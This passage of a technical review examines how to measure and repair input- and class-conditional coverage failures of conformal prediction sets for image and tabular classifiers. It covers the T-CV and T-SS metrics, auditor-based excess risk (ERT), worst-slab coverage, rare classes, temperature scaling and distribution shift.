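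T-CV is less sensitive than SSCV to how the groups are drawn. With 30, 50 or 100 ease groups, the average T-CV was 0.284, 0.304 and 0.327 for the softmax score, and 0.054, 0.065 and 0.078 for APS. The rise is partly noise, since smaller groups give less precise coverage estimates and T-CV takes the worst of them. With 50 groups of 400 images, a predictor with exactly 90% coverage everywhere would typically have a T-CV just under 0.04. Jang and Lee built predictors with a separate threshold for each ease group. Their average T-CV was 0.050 with the softmax score and 0.045 with SAPS, both close to what noise alone would give. This is less surprising because the same measure of ease formed the groups for calibration and for the test.

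### Do harder images get larger sets?

The other metric, T-SS, is based on set size instead of coverage. For each ease group, Jang and Lee compute the average rank of the true label and the average set size, then fit a straight line through the groups. T-SS is the R² of that line, the share of the variation in set size that it explains, with a minus sign if the line slopes downwards. A value near 1 means set size rises steadily with difficulty. For the softmax score on ViT-H-14 at the 80% target, T-SS was −0.581 because the hard images were the ones with empty sets.

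The validation of T-SS covered all 36 pairings of nine networks with four methods. Each pairing was tested on 1,000 random samples of 2,000 images. Within each sample, repeated comparisons of small groups of images gave the rate at which the harder group had the larger average set size. A rank correlation then measured how closely each of five metrics followed this rate from sample to sample.

| Metric | Average rank | Times ranked first |
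|---|---|---|
| T-SS | 1.33 | 24 |
| Deficit | 1.72 | 12 |
| SSCV | 3.58 | 0 |
| ESCV | 4.07 | 0 |
| Excess | 4.17 | 0 |

Deficit is the number of labels a set would need to add to include the true label, and Excess is the number it could lose and still include it. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.86 for T-SS and between −0.20 and 0.14 for SSCV.

This is weak evidence against SSCV. The experiment tests whether harder groups get larger sets, which is almost the definition of T-SS, whereas SSCV was designed to measure coverage. A predictor can give harder images larger sets that are still far too small. The predictor stays the same within each of the 36 comparisons, so the metrics differ between samples only because the images do. The results therefore show which metrics follow chance variation in set sizes, not which metric would pick out the better of two predictors. The comparison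 also leaves out T-CV, the metric that competes directly with SSCV.

Jang and Lee report that T-SS tends to fall as networks get more accurate. With a separate softmax threshold for each ease group, it was 0.926 on ResNet-18, which is right 70% of the time, and 0.627 on ViT-H-14. They suspect that an accurate network ranks the true label first in almost every group, which leaves little variation in difficulty to compare with set size. For a network that was always right, T-SS would be undefined. Both metrics also become less useful when the permitted error rate is 15% or 20%, because sets are then small even for hard images. Jang and Lee therefore recommend T-SS for comparing methods on the same network with a reasonably strict target. T-SS values from different networks can't be compared.

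Another weakness of T-CV is that it counts an image as easy if the network's prediction is stable under noise, even if that prediction is wrong. If a network mistakes a certain kind of water jug for a pitcher, with or without added noise, those jugs count as easy. They share a group with hundreds of images that the network classifies correctly, so the group's coverage can be close to 90% even if no prediction set for those jugs contains the right label.

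## Can a model trained to predict coverage find failures that fixed groups miss?

People choose groups such as class, set size and ease without knowing where the prediction sets fail. If the failures don't match those groups, as with the water jugs that the network rates as easy, every group can seem to have good coverage. Braun and colleagues instead train a classifier to search for the failures.

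Researchers can label each test input Z = 1 if its prediction set contains the true label and Z = 0 if it doesn't, then train a second classifier, which some papers call the *auditor*, to predict Z from the input alone. If coverage is 90% at every input, the input gives no information about Z, so no prediction is better than a constant 0.9. If the auditor does better than that constant on inputs it wasn't trained on, coverage at some inputs must differ from the target.

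### Excess risk of the target coverage

Deciding which prediction is better requires a loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions. Write t for the target 1 − α, p(x) for the true coverage at input x, and ℓ(q, Z) for the loss from predicting q when the outcome is Z. The *excess risk of the target coverage*, or ERT, is

ERT = E[ℓ(t, Z)] − E[ℓ(p(X), Z)],

the average loss from always predicting the target minus the average loss from predicting the true coverage. The loss has to be *proper*, which means that predicting the true probability gives the lowest expected loss.

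The squared loss (q − Z)² is proper. At an input with coverage p, the expected loss from predicting q is

E[(q − Z)²] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of Z and is the same for every prediction, so it cancels in the subtraction. Always predicting t adds (t − p)² to the expected loss, while predicting p adds nothing. With the squared loss, ERT is therefore E[(p(X) − t)²], the mean squared deviation of coverage from the target. Braun and colleagues call this version L2-ERT.

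Since nobody knows p(x), the auditor's prediction h(x) has to stand in for it, and the same algebra gives

L2-ERT(h) = E[(p(X) − t)²] − E[(h(X) − p(X))²].

The subtracted term is the auditor's mean squared error, which is never negative, so an imperfect auditor gives a value below the true one on average. The same is true of any proper loss. A weak auditor can therefore miss a coverage failure, but it can indicate one that doesn't exist only by chance, when a finite test set gives too high a value.

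In the earlier two-class example, half of the inputs have 80% coverage and the other half have 100%, so the true L2-ERT is 0.1² = 0.01. An auditor that predicts 85% and 95% instead of 80% and 100% gives an estimate of 0.01 − 0.05² = 0.0075.

Braun and colleagues recommend a different version, L1-ERT, as the default. It estimates the average absolute deviation E|p(X) − t| using the loss sgn(q − t) × (t − Z), where sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The prediction affects this loss only by being above or below the target. The auditor that predicts 85% and 95% is on the correct side of 90% for every input, so it recovers the full deviation of 0.10.

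L1-ERT is closely related to the coverage gap. The auditor splits the test inputs into those it predicts will be overcovered and those it predicts will be undercovered. L1-ERT adds the excess coverage of the first group to the shortfall of the second, each weighted by its share of the inputs. Because the auditor is trained on other data and L1-ERT takes no absolute values, chance errors cancel instead of adding up. A predictor with exactly 90% coverage everywhere has an expected L1-ERT of 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.3/√m for m test inputs, or 0.008 for 1,500 inputs.

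A third version, KL-ERT, uses the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the auditor gave to the actual outcome. This loss heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. More generally, Braun and colleagues prove that a suitable loss exists for any convex measure of distance from the target.

ERT also counts a coverage error that is the same everywhere. With a 90% target, a predictor with 93% coverage at every input has an L1-ERT of 0.03. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* proposes measuring the variance of p(X), which is 0 for this predictor. L2-ERT is this variance plus the squared difference between marginal coverage and the target. The variance limits how many inputs can have low coverage. With a 90% target and a variance of 0.01, at most a tenth of inputs can have coverage below 60%. An ERT estimate tends to be too low,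 so using it in this bound would make the bound too optimistic.

For the earlier predictor that always returns {A}, ERT can also separate two cases that SSCV can't. The true L1-ERT is 0 if the inputs carry no information about the class. If the inputs determine the class, 10% of them have no coverage and 90% have full coverage, so L1-ERT is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, the highest possible value when marginal coverage is 90%.

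When photographs determine their labels, the same calculation gives every non-randomised predictor with 90% marginal coverage a true L1-ERT of 0.18, however good it is. Differences in measured ERT between such predictors reflect how much of the failure an auditor can predict, which is arguably what a user wants to know. The ideal randomised predictor has an ERT of 0, so it causes no false alarm if the auditor is given only the photograph. An auditor that also received the set size would learn that empty sets always miss.

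### How to compute it

Training and scoring the auditor on the same inputs would let it memorise which ones were missed, and even a perfect predictor would seem to fail. Braun and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation.

1. Build the prediction set for each test input and record Z.
2. Divide the test inputs at random into k parts of about equal size. Five is the usual number.
3. For each part, train an auditor on the other parts and use it to predict coverage for the inputs in this one.
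4. For each input, subtract the loss of the auditor's prediction from the loss of the constant 1 − α. The average of these differences is the estimate.

ERT can be split into an overcoverage part and an undercoverage part, which add up to the total. Raising every coverage prediction below the target to the target leaves only the overcoverage part, and lowering every prediction above the target to the target leaves only the undercoverage part. Braun and colleagues checked this with intervals that had exactly 90% coverage at every input but a stated target of 80%. As expected, they measured 0.10 for overcoverage and 0 for undercoverage.

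The auditor's predictions can also help the people who receive the prediction sets. A doctor could see an estimate that sets for patients like this one contain the right diagnosis about 72% of the time, although the estimate has no guarantee. The target coverage can also vary between inputs, which may help in classification, where the number of labels is finite and constant coverage may be impossible.

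Braun and Holzmüller maintain *Covmetrics*, a Python package that computes ERT from a table of input features, the Z values and α. By default it uses five parts, the L1 loss and LightGBM, a fast method that combines many small decision trees. It also includes the older checks described below. MAPIE now uses *Covmetrics* to compute ERT and worst-slab coverage.

### Older checks as simpler auditors

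Many researchers measure CovGap on groups of similar inputs instead of classes, usually forming the groups with k-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby points. This amounts to using an auditor that predicts the average coverage of an input's group. The auditor is crude, and it is also scored on the same data used to compute the averages, which causes CovGap's noise floor.

Researchers usually summarise feature-stratified coverage by the lowest coverage of any group. *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) uses the difference between the highest and lowest coverage of ten k-means groups, so overcoverage counts too. With about 750 test points per group and a 90% target, even a predictor with exact coverage everywhere would have an expected difference of about 3.4 points because of sampling noise.

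*Worst-slab coverage* doesn't need groups chosen in advance. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, define a slab as the set of inputs x with a ≤ v·x ≤ b for some direction v, which is the region between two parallel planes. They draw 1,000 random directions and, for each one, find the slab with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a share δ of the test inputs, such as 20%. Later work usually reports the minimum over all directions.

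Cauchois and colleagues measured worst-slab coverage on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, using the 1,536 numbers in a network's final layer as features. Coverage was 5 to 7 points higher for APS than for a baseline with one cut-off on the network's label scores. The comparison is reasonably fair because the same search was run on the same images for both methods, but the absolute values are harder to trust.

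Like the lowest class coverage, the minimum over slabs is too low on average, and the bias grows with the number of features. With one feature, all directions give the same slabs. With many features, random directions point in very different ways and select different sets of test inputs, so the search has more chances to find an unlucky one. The bound that Cauchois and colleagues prove allows the measured minimum to fall below the target by an amount proportional to

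√(min(d, log |V|) × log n / (δn)),

where d is the number of features, |V| the number of directions and n the number of test inputs. With 1,000 directions, this stops growing at around ten features. Braun and colleagues confirmed the effect by drawing Z independently of the inputs, so that coverage was perfect by construction. The average worst-slab coverage still fell as they added features.

Romano and colleagues remove the bias by finding the worst slab on 25% of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other 75%. The measured coverage should then be close to the target for any method with exact input-conditional coverage. The split works for the same reason as in held-out ERT, but this measure can detect only failures concentrated in one slab. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) reports this version alongside L1-ERT and L2-ERT.

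Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, avoid groups. They show that for intervals built from the true quantiles, the length of an interval is independent of whether it misses, a result closely related to the proposition behind size-stratified coverage. They measure dependence between length and misses with Pearson's correlation, which detects only linear relationships, and the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can also detect other kinds. Both measures amount to an auditor with one feature, set size, so like size-stratified coverage, they cannot detect failures when all sets have the same size.

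### A test with a known answer

The two predictors with nearly equal CovGaps in the discussion of sampling noise come from a simulation that Braun and colleagues used to compare all of these checks. Only the first of its eight input features affects the outcome, a number with mean 0 whose spread grows as that feature moves away from 0 in either direction. One predictor, standard conformal prediction calibrated on 3,000 examples, gave every input an interval of the same length, which is too long near 0 and too short at the extremes. The other used the ideal intervals, computed from the true distribution. The table compares their CovGaps with the results of the other checks on the same 1,500 test points.

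| Check | Perfect value | Equal-length intervals | Ideal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-ERT | 0 | 0.091 | −0.005 |
| L2-ERT | 0 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| CovGap on groups of similar inputs | 0 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest group coverage | 0.9 | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.9 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Size-stratified coverage, deviation from target | 0 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
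| HSIC | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The true average deviation for the equal-length intervals is 0.098, so L1-ERT recovers nearly all of it. The slightly negative value for the ideal intervals is within chance variation around 0. Checks based on set size fail because the sizes are constant. Worst-slab coverage is low for the equal-length intervals but almost as low for the ideal ones. With 5,000 test points, the group-based gap was still nearly the same for both. With 50,000, worst-slab coverage was still too low for the ideal intervals.

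This simulation suits a trained auditor because seven of the eight features are noise, and k-means gives them as much weight as the one that matters. Grouping the inputs by the first feature alone would also have found the failure, but the auditor works without anyone knowing which feature to use. In a harder simulation, the spread of the outcome tripled in ten narrow bands of the first feature. With 3,000 test points, a LightGBM auditor tracked the drops in coverage, while the group-based estimate missed them.

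### How much depends on the auditor

The true ERT is unknown on real data, but each auditor's estimate is a lower bound on it, so apart from noise, the higher estimate is closer to the truth. Braun and colleagues compared seven auditors on eight regression datasets, with intervals of equal length and test sets of various sizes. For each dataset, they took the highest ERT that any auditor reached at any test set size as 100%. The table gives four of the averages.

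| Auditor | Share of highest L1-ERT | Share of highest L2-ERT | Seconds per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL, a neural network pretrained on tables | 72.7% | 54.0% | 16.0, on a GPU |
| LightGBM | 68.9% | 46.4% | 2.4 |
| Random forest | 67.3% | 36.9% | 4.4 |
| Groups of similar inputs | 33.7% | 10.5% | 0.2 |

The groups recover less than half as much as the best auditor. The true coverage error is unknown and may be larger than anything an auditor found, so the 72.7% is not a share of it. The averages also include small test sets, which give every auditor little data to learn from.

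A model trained to predict coverage can miss a failure if it is too simple to represent it. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) computes ERT with logistic regression, which can only represent coverage that rises or falls steadily along some direction, and rightly warns that the result gives little information about other patterns. In the simulation above, coverage falls equally on both sides of 0, so the best logistic regression would predict about the same coverage everywhere and ERT would be close to 0.

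Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, trained a similar auditor and found that logistic regression failed badly at ranking prediction methods on nonlinear data. They suggest using at least about 800 examples for standard regression tasks. Their *conditional validity index* is the average distance between the auditor's predictions and the target. It does not compare losses, so a poor auditor can cause the opposite error, a false alarm. If true coverage is 90% everywhere and the auditor predicts 85% or 95% at random, the index is 0.05, while the expected L1-ERT is 0 and the expected L2-ERT is −0.0025. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by recalibrating the auditor's probabilities, and on nine real datasets its predictions were typically within one percentage point of observed coverage.

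The method shows where coverage fails. On hourly bicycle rentals, standard intervals had close to 90% coverage overall, but the auditor found clear undercoverage at peak commuting hours. Intervals that adapt to local uncertainty reduced this undercoverage.

Braun and colleagues also used ERT to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 regression datasets. Methods designed for input-conditional coverage generally had the lowest L1-ERT, often with larger sets. On one dataset, for example, scaling each interval by the estimated local spread cut L1-ERT from 0.098 to 0.014 and made the intervals about 12% longer.

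### Image classifiers

In their image experiments, Braun and colleagues tested only the softmax score and APS, on four datasets of small pictures. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a small convolutional network on the other three.

| Images | L1-ERT, softmax | L1-ERT, APS | KL-ERT, softmax | KL-ERT, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.145 | 0.150 | −0.187 | −0.216 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.098 | 0.165 | −0.068 | −0.260 |
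| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.028 | −0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.409 | 0.191 |

The true KL-ERT can't be negative. A value of −0.260 means that the auditor's probabilities were much worse than a constant prediction, probably because it was overconfident, and is not evidence of good coverage. APS on FashionMNIST has the worst coverage in the table by L1-ERT, which ignores overconfidence, but ranking methods from lowest to highest KL-ERT would put it first.

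At a 90% target, APS without randomisation has an L1-ERT of 0.165, close to the maximum of 0.18, so the auditor could predict almost every miss. This is likely because, without randomisation, APS gives empty sets to the easiest images, which an auditor can easily learn to recognise. Braun and colleagues stopped training early to limit empty sets, but some probably remained, and ERT counts them as misses.

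On CIFAR-100, the softmax score does better on L1-ERT and APS does better on KL-ERT. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the softmax score's larger number of empty sets, which the logarithmic loss penalises more heavily. That can't be the whole explanation, because the true KL-ERT is at most 2.6 times the true L1-ERT. At a 90% target, an image with no coverage adds 0.9 to the L1 total and 2.3 to the KL total, and no other deviation has a higher ratio of KL to L1. If the softmax score's KL-ERT of 0.409 is right, its true L1-ERT is at least 0.16, and the estimate of 0.007 misses nearly all of it.

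The KL figure of 0.409 is also doubtful. When coverage is 90%, always predicting 0.9 gives an average logarithmic loss of 0.325, and no auditor can reduce the loss by more than that. So 0.409 is possible only if coverage on the test images was well below 90% or the target was lower. Neither figure is a sound basis for choosing between the two scores.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* estimates coverage at each CIFAR-10 image from its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space, then computes the variance of these estimates. With a 95% coverage target, all four conformal methods had a variance of 0.007 or 0.008. But the rule for choosing the number of neighbours gives only eight, so even a predictor with exactly 95% coverage everywhere would have a variance of about 0.05 × 0.95/8 = 0.006. Most of the measured variance is therefore probably noise.

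Braun and colleagues tested no text classifiers, and they compared auditors only on tabular data. For images and text, they recommend choosing an auditor that does well on standard benchmarks for that type of data. Their CIFAR-100 auditor was the ResNet itself with a new final layer, which saves a lot of training but may make the auditor miss the same distinctions as the classifier. If the network's features don't separate water jugs from pitchers, for example, the auditor can't learn that the jugs are the ones going uncovered.

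## What do the diagnostics show for rare classes, large pretrained models and shifted data?

An auditor can learn where coverage fails only if the test data contain enough misses, and rare classes have few test images. Among the 1,081 plant species in PlantNet-300k, common ones have thousands of training images and rare ones have a handful. Rare classes are often the ones that matter most, and Ding, Fermanian and Salmon point out that most of the threatened species in PlantNet-300k are rare. They also describe a feedback loop in which people label new photographs by choosing from a model's suggestions, developers train the next model on those labels, and species missing from the suggestions slowly drop out of the model.

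### Common and rare classes

Liu and colleagues ran experiments on long-tailed versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-100, in which the training, calibration and test images all have skewed class frequencies. Besides CovGap, they report a *head–tail gap*, which is the difference in coverage between the head and tail classes. The head is the smallest group of common classes that makes up half of the data, and the tail is the rest.

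The table gives their results for standard calibration at a 90% target on the larger ImageNet test set, which has about eight images per class. The network classifies 48% of these images correctly. The fixed-size method returns the same number of top-ranked labels for every image. The head–tail gaps come from separate runs with slightly smaller sets.

| Score | Marginal coverage | CovGap | Head–tail gap | Labels per set |
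|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 89.9% | 14.4 points | 7.5 points | 16.9 |
| APS | 90.1% | 13.4 points | 2.8 points | 38.4 |
| RAPS | 90.0% | 14.3 points | 7.3 points | 18.3 |
| Fixed size | 90.0% | 14.4 points | 9.5 points | 23.6 |

The four methods have almost the same CovGap but clearly different head–tail gaps. The softmax score covers about 94% of images from common classes and 86% of images from rare ones, a head–tail gap of 7.5 points. APS cuts the gap to 2.8 points, but its prediction sets contain more than twice as many labels. Each half of the test set has about 4,200 images, so chance alone would produce a head–tail gap of only about 0.5 points. On the same images, chance alone would produce a CovGap of at least 8.

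The problem is even clearer on the smaller ImageNet test set, which has about two and a half images per class. The training images are the same, and the head–tail gap for the softmax score is again 7.5 points, but CovGap rises from 14.4 to 18.9, as we would expect from the extra sampling noise. With a 95% target, CovGap for APS on this test set was 9.6 points, but a predictor with exact coverage would have at least 8.8, so the 9.6 is almost useless for judging the method.

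On long-tailed CIFAR-100, all four scores again undercover the tail. The gaps are 4.8 to 6.5 points when the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest, and 3.9 to 5.5 points when it has 50 times as many. The softmax score also had its largest CovGap on the imbalanced wildlife photographs that Ding and colleagues tested in 2023. There is therefore good evidence that standard calibration undercovers rare classes and that the gap is smaller with APS.

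Because the head–tail gap pools all the rare classes, it can still miss single classes with very low coverage.

### Accurate networks with badly covered classes

Fillioux and colleagues studied balanced data, in which no class is rare. They kept 17 pretrained image networks unchanged and trained one linear classification layer on top of each. The table shows four of the networks on ImageNet with a 90% coverage target. VICReg and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, CLIP learned to match images with captions, and the LLaVa network is the image encoder of a vision-language model. Each cell gives the coverage of the worst-covered class and the average set size.

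| Network | Accuracy | Softmax score | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg (ResNet-50) | 72% | 47%, 4.2 labels | 57%, 14.2 labels | 45%, 5.7 labels |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 72% | 43%, 3.0 labels | 56%, 9.5 labels | 42%, 3.7 labels |
| LLaVa | 85% | 42%, 1.3 labels | 54%, 3.8 labels | 51%, 1.6 labels |
| DINOv2-G | 87% | 24%, 1.2 labels | 46%, 4.1 labels | 35%, 1.4 labels |

Marginal coverage is 90% in every case. Chance can't explain the low figures, because even with only 25 test images per class, the lowest class coverage would typically be about 68% by chance.

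More accurate networks generally have smaller sets, but they don't cover their worst-covered class any better. DINOv2-G makes half as many errors as VICReg, but with the softmax score its worst class has half the coverage of VICReg's. This is probably because DINOv2-G's first guess alone is almost accurate enough to reach 90% coverage. Most of its sets contain one label, so a class that it regularly mistakes for another goes uncovered. VICReg needs about four labels per image, and the additional labels often include the right one for classes that are easy to confuse.

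In a more extreme case, DINOv2-G classifies 92% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, which is above the coverage target. Its softmax sets average 0.95 labels, so at least 5% of them are empty, the same failure that Jang and Lee saw with ViT-H-14. Many of the empty sets probably belong to a few hard classes. DINOv2-G's worst class has 58% coverage, compared with 70% for VICReg, which classifies only 65% of the images correctly. With APS, DINOv2-G's sets average 1.9 labels and the worst class has 78% coverage. Setting the target below the network's accuracy seems to be a bad choice for the softmax score.

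The way a network was trained may also matter, but the evidence is a single comparison. Fillioux and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet with labels and a network of the same design trained on captions (MetaCLIP). Both classify about 76% of images correctly. APS sets average 38.8 labels for the first network and 9.4 for the second, and coverage of the worst class is 50% and 54%, respectively. The two networks learned from different amounts of data, so the difference in set size can't be attributed to the training method.

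### Adapting a network with a few labelled images

CLIP can classify images without training on the classes, by comparing each image with a written description of every label. Fillioux and colleagues compared CLIP used this way with four methods that adapt it using 16 labelled images per class. The results are averages over 11 datasets, and the ranges cover the four methods.

| Score | CovGap before | CovGap after | Labels per set before | Labels per set after |
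|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 11.4 points | 8.3–8.8 points | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| APS | 9.4 points | 5.9–6.0 points | 7.0 | 2.9–3.5 |
| RAPS | 10.2 points | 6.4–6.7 points | 6.5 | 2.5–2.6 |

Adaptation reduces both the gap and the set size, which changing the score rarely does. It gives the network new information about the classes, so coverage can improve without adding labels to the prediction sets.

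Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, is an exception. The softmax score's gap rose from 13.6 points to about 15, and the average set shrank from 0.94 labels to 0.91. As with CIFAR-100, more accurate predictions seem to have led to more empty sets. The benefit also didn't carry over when Fillioux and colleagues adapted CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on altered versions of ImageNet, where the average gap changed by at most 0.3 points.

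### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident, and the most common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities flatter. Temperature scaling keeps the order of the labels for any one image but changes their probabilities, and therefore the scores that conformal prediction computes from them.

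Fillioux and colleagues tried 14 values of T and found that 1.1 usually gave the closest match between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet. They then repeated the conformal calibration for all 17 networks.

| Score | Networks whose worst class gained coverage | Average change in its coverage | Change in set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 5 of 17 | −0.3 points | almost none |
| APS | 15 of 17 | +1.3 points | 17% to 43% larger |
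| RAPS | 16 of 17 | +1.1 points | within 6% either way |

The changes in coverage are small. With APS they also require larger prediction sets. A flatter distribution gives more probability to hundreds of unlikely labels, so the running total needs more labels to reach the threshold. RAPS gets nearly the same improvement without larger sets because its penalty keeps those labels out.

For CLIP, APS had a CovGap of 5.7 points at T = 1.1, close to its lowest value at any temperature, while the gap for RAPS kept falling from 7.0 to 6.4 points as T rose. These figures also contain noise. If the test images were half of ImageNet's validation set, chance alone would give a gap of 4.9 points, and the true gap for APS would be nearer to 3.

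Other corrections can make the results much worse. *Histogram binning* sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and replaces each with the observed rate at which predictions in its bin are correct. With 100 bins, the APS sets for CLIP grew from 9.5 labels to 337, and coverage of the worst class fell from 56% to 37%. This is probably because most of the 1,000 labels have tiny probabilities, so they fall into the same bin and can no longer be ranked.

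Even a well-chosen temperature can't correct confident mistakes, which are the most dangerous errors. Kaur and colleagues applied temperature scaling, then grouped images from ImageNet, Places365 and the long-tailed versions of both by the network's confidence and the rank of the true label. Among images that the network got wrong, coverage fell as confidence rose. A single temperature flattens the probabilities of right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers.

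Grouping by the true label's rank can make even a perfect predictor look uneven, as in the earlier example with three labels. Kaur and colleagues therefore also group images by a *trust score*, which depends only on the image and the training data. It is the distance from the image to the nearest training image of any class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class. A low score means the image looks more like another class than like the predicted class. They use the score as a stand-in for the true label's rank, which is unknown when the prediction set is made.

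### Test data from a new setting

All of these measurements use calibration and test images from the same source. When the source changes, conformal prediction no longer guarantees marginal coverage.

Fillioux and colleagues calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on four shifted collections. The hardest was ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that earlier networks misclassified. On ImageNet-A, CLIP's coverage was 65% with the softmax score (6.8 labels per set on average), 62% with RAPS (6.5 labels) and 91% with APS (39.4 labels). APS coverage stayed between 86% and 93% on all four collections and with all three networks they tested.

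APS sets grow on unfamiliar images because the network usually spreads its probability over many labels there. Sets built from the softmax score can't grow as much, because if the cut-off is a probability of 0.05, at most 20 labels can reach it. The penalty in RAPS also limits set growth.

Good marginal coverage did not ensure good coverage for every class. On ImageNet-A, the worst class had 0% coverage with all three scores, including APS. Coverage of the other classes clustered around the target with APS, but was spread almost evenly between very low and full coverage with RAPS.

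The evidence that APS is resilient comes mainly from this one study. But Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that switching to APS or RAPS didn't remove the shortfall in a network that recognises human actions.

Han and colleagues used the softmax score for their main comparison of six shifts. Two used the NTU data, in which a network identifies 60 actions from recordings of people's skeletons, and the test recordings show new people or a new camera view. A third used a different sensor and five shared actions. The other three used CLIP without adaptation. One of these calibrated on clean CIFAR-100 images and tested on noisy ones, and the other two calibrated on clip art or sketches and tested on photographs.

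The first figure in each cell is for a single threshold shared by all classes, and the second is for a separate threshold for each class. Both kinds of threshold were computed from the old setting. "Weakest tenth" is the average coverage of the 10% of classes with the lowest coverage.

| Shift | Marginal coverage | Weakest tenth | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people (60 actions) | 88% → 88% | 74% → 81% | 70% → 77% | 3.9 → 4.7 |
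| New camera view (60 actions) | 92% → 93% | 83% → 90% | 80% → 88% | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| New sensor (5 actions) | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Noisy images (CIFAR-100) | 84% → 82% | 56% → 71% | 39% → 67% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs (65 objects) | 98% → 97% | 82% → 89% | 19% → 86% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to photographs (345 objects) | 97% → 95% | 87% → 78% | 46% → 62% | 4.9 → 13.9 |

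Han and colleagues averaged each class's coverage over ten random splits before identifying the worst class, which reduces noise. Each split had about 50 test images per class for CIFAR-100, 34 for the clip-art test and 254 for the sketch test.

### Why the average stays high while classes fail

A shift rarely affects all classes equally, and marginal coverage reflects only the net change. In the clip-art test, most objects were probably easier for CLIP to recognise in photographs, so the threshold from clip art was looser than necessary and overall coverage rose to 98%. But one class had only 19% coverage. If the 65 classes were equally common, it would lower the average by only 1.2 points. With new people, the six actions with the lowest coverage averaged 74%, while the other 54 averaged about 90%.

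Separate thresholds for each class, set on data from the old setting, help if each class's scores change little. They raised the coverage of the weakest tenth in four of the six tests. In the sketch test they lowered it in all ten splits and nearly tripled the set size. An object that CLIP recognises easily in sketches gets a strict threshold, which excludes the correct label too often if photographs of that object are harder to recognise. An evaluator with labels only from the old setting couldn't have told whether separate thresholds would help or hurt.

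### Why new labels are necessary

Unlabelled images from the new setting can't settle the matter either. Han and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that look identical without new labels. Suppose a kitchen-goods company collects new photographs, 50 of which clearly show jugs and 50 of which show odd vessels that the network scores badly as jugs. The odd vessels could be all jugs or all vases. The photographs and the old labels are the same in both cases, so any method without new labels must treat them alike.

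If the odd vessels are jugs, 90 of the 100 jugs must be covered. Even if all 50 clear jugs are covered, at least 40 of the 50 odd vessels need "jug" in their sets. If the odd vessels are vases, those 40 labels are useless, but a method that must guarantee coverage in both cases has to include them anyway. More unlabelled photographs won't help, because they only show more precisely what the vessels look like, not which class they belong to.

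The proof rules out a method that works for every shift, but a method can still work for a particular one. If only the class frequencies change and the images within each class look the same as before, separate class thresholds from the old setting remain valid. Han and colleagues simulated this case with 60 classes and found 89% coverage for the worst class, compared with 80% for a correction designed for a different kind of shift. The choice of method therefore depends on an assumption about the shift that unlabelled data can't generally confirm.

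Recalibration requires a moderate number of new labels when there are few classes and a large number when there are many. In the test with new people, Han and colleagues recomputed the thresholds from labelled recordings of those people. With 19 labels per action, the weakest tenth had 76% coverage, worse than the 79% from the old thresholds in the same run, and the sets were larger. The new thresholds overtook the old ones at about 42 labels per action. With all the available labels, at least 161 per action, the weakest tenth reached 84%.

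That last figure is about what sampling noise would produce, so it may not reflect a remaining failure. The smallest action had about 107 test recordings. If every action had that many, and a threshold computed from 161 labels, the lowest six of the 60 measured coverages would average about 84%, even though each action's true coverage is 90% on average.

A guarantee for all classes at once requires more labels. For 95% confidence that every one of 60 classes has at least 90% coverage, each class needs at least 74 labels before its threshold becomes finite. For 345 classes, each needs at least 91. Rare classes are again the main problem, because a random sample contains mostly common classes. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest, and drew 31,395 labels at random, enough for 91 per class if divided equally. On average, 59% of the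 classes still had too few labels for a finite threshold.

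## What can be done about a coverage gap, and what does it cost?

Every repair for a coverage gap requires more labelled data, enlarges the prediction sets or weakens the guarantee. The right repair depends on where coverage fails. The threshold has to vary between classes if whole classes fall below the target, and between inputs if certain kinds of input do.

### A separate threshold for each class

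Classwise calibration splits the calibration set by true label and runs the standard procedure on each part, so each class y gets its own threshold from its n_y calibration images. A new image of class y is one more draw from that class, so the ranking argument behind the marginal guarantee also holds within the class. Every class therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α, however inaccurate the network is.

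A class's threshold is finite only if n_y, its number of calibration images, is at least 1/α − 1, which is nine images for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With eight images and a 90% target, even the largest score is too low a threshold, because a ninth image has a one-in-nine chance of scoring worse than all of them, and that 11.1% miss rate exceeds the 10% allowed. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the label goes into every prediction set, whatever the image shows.

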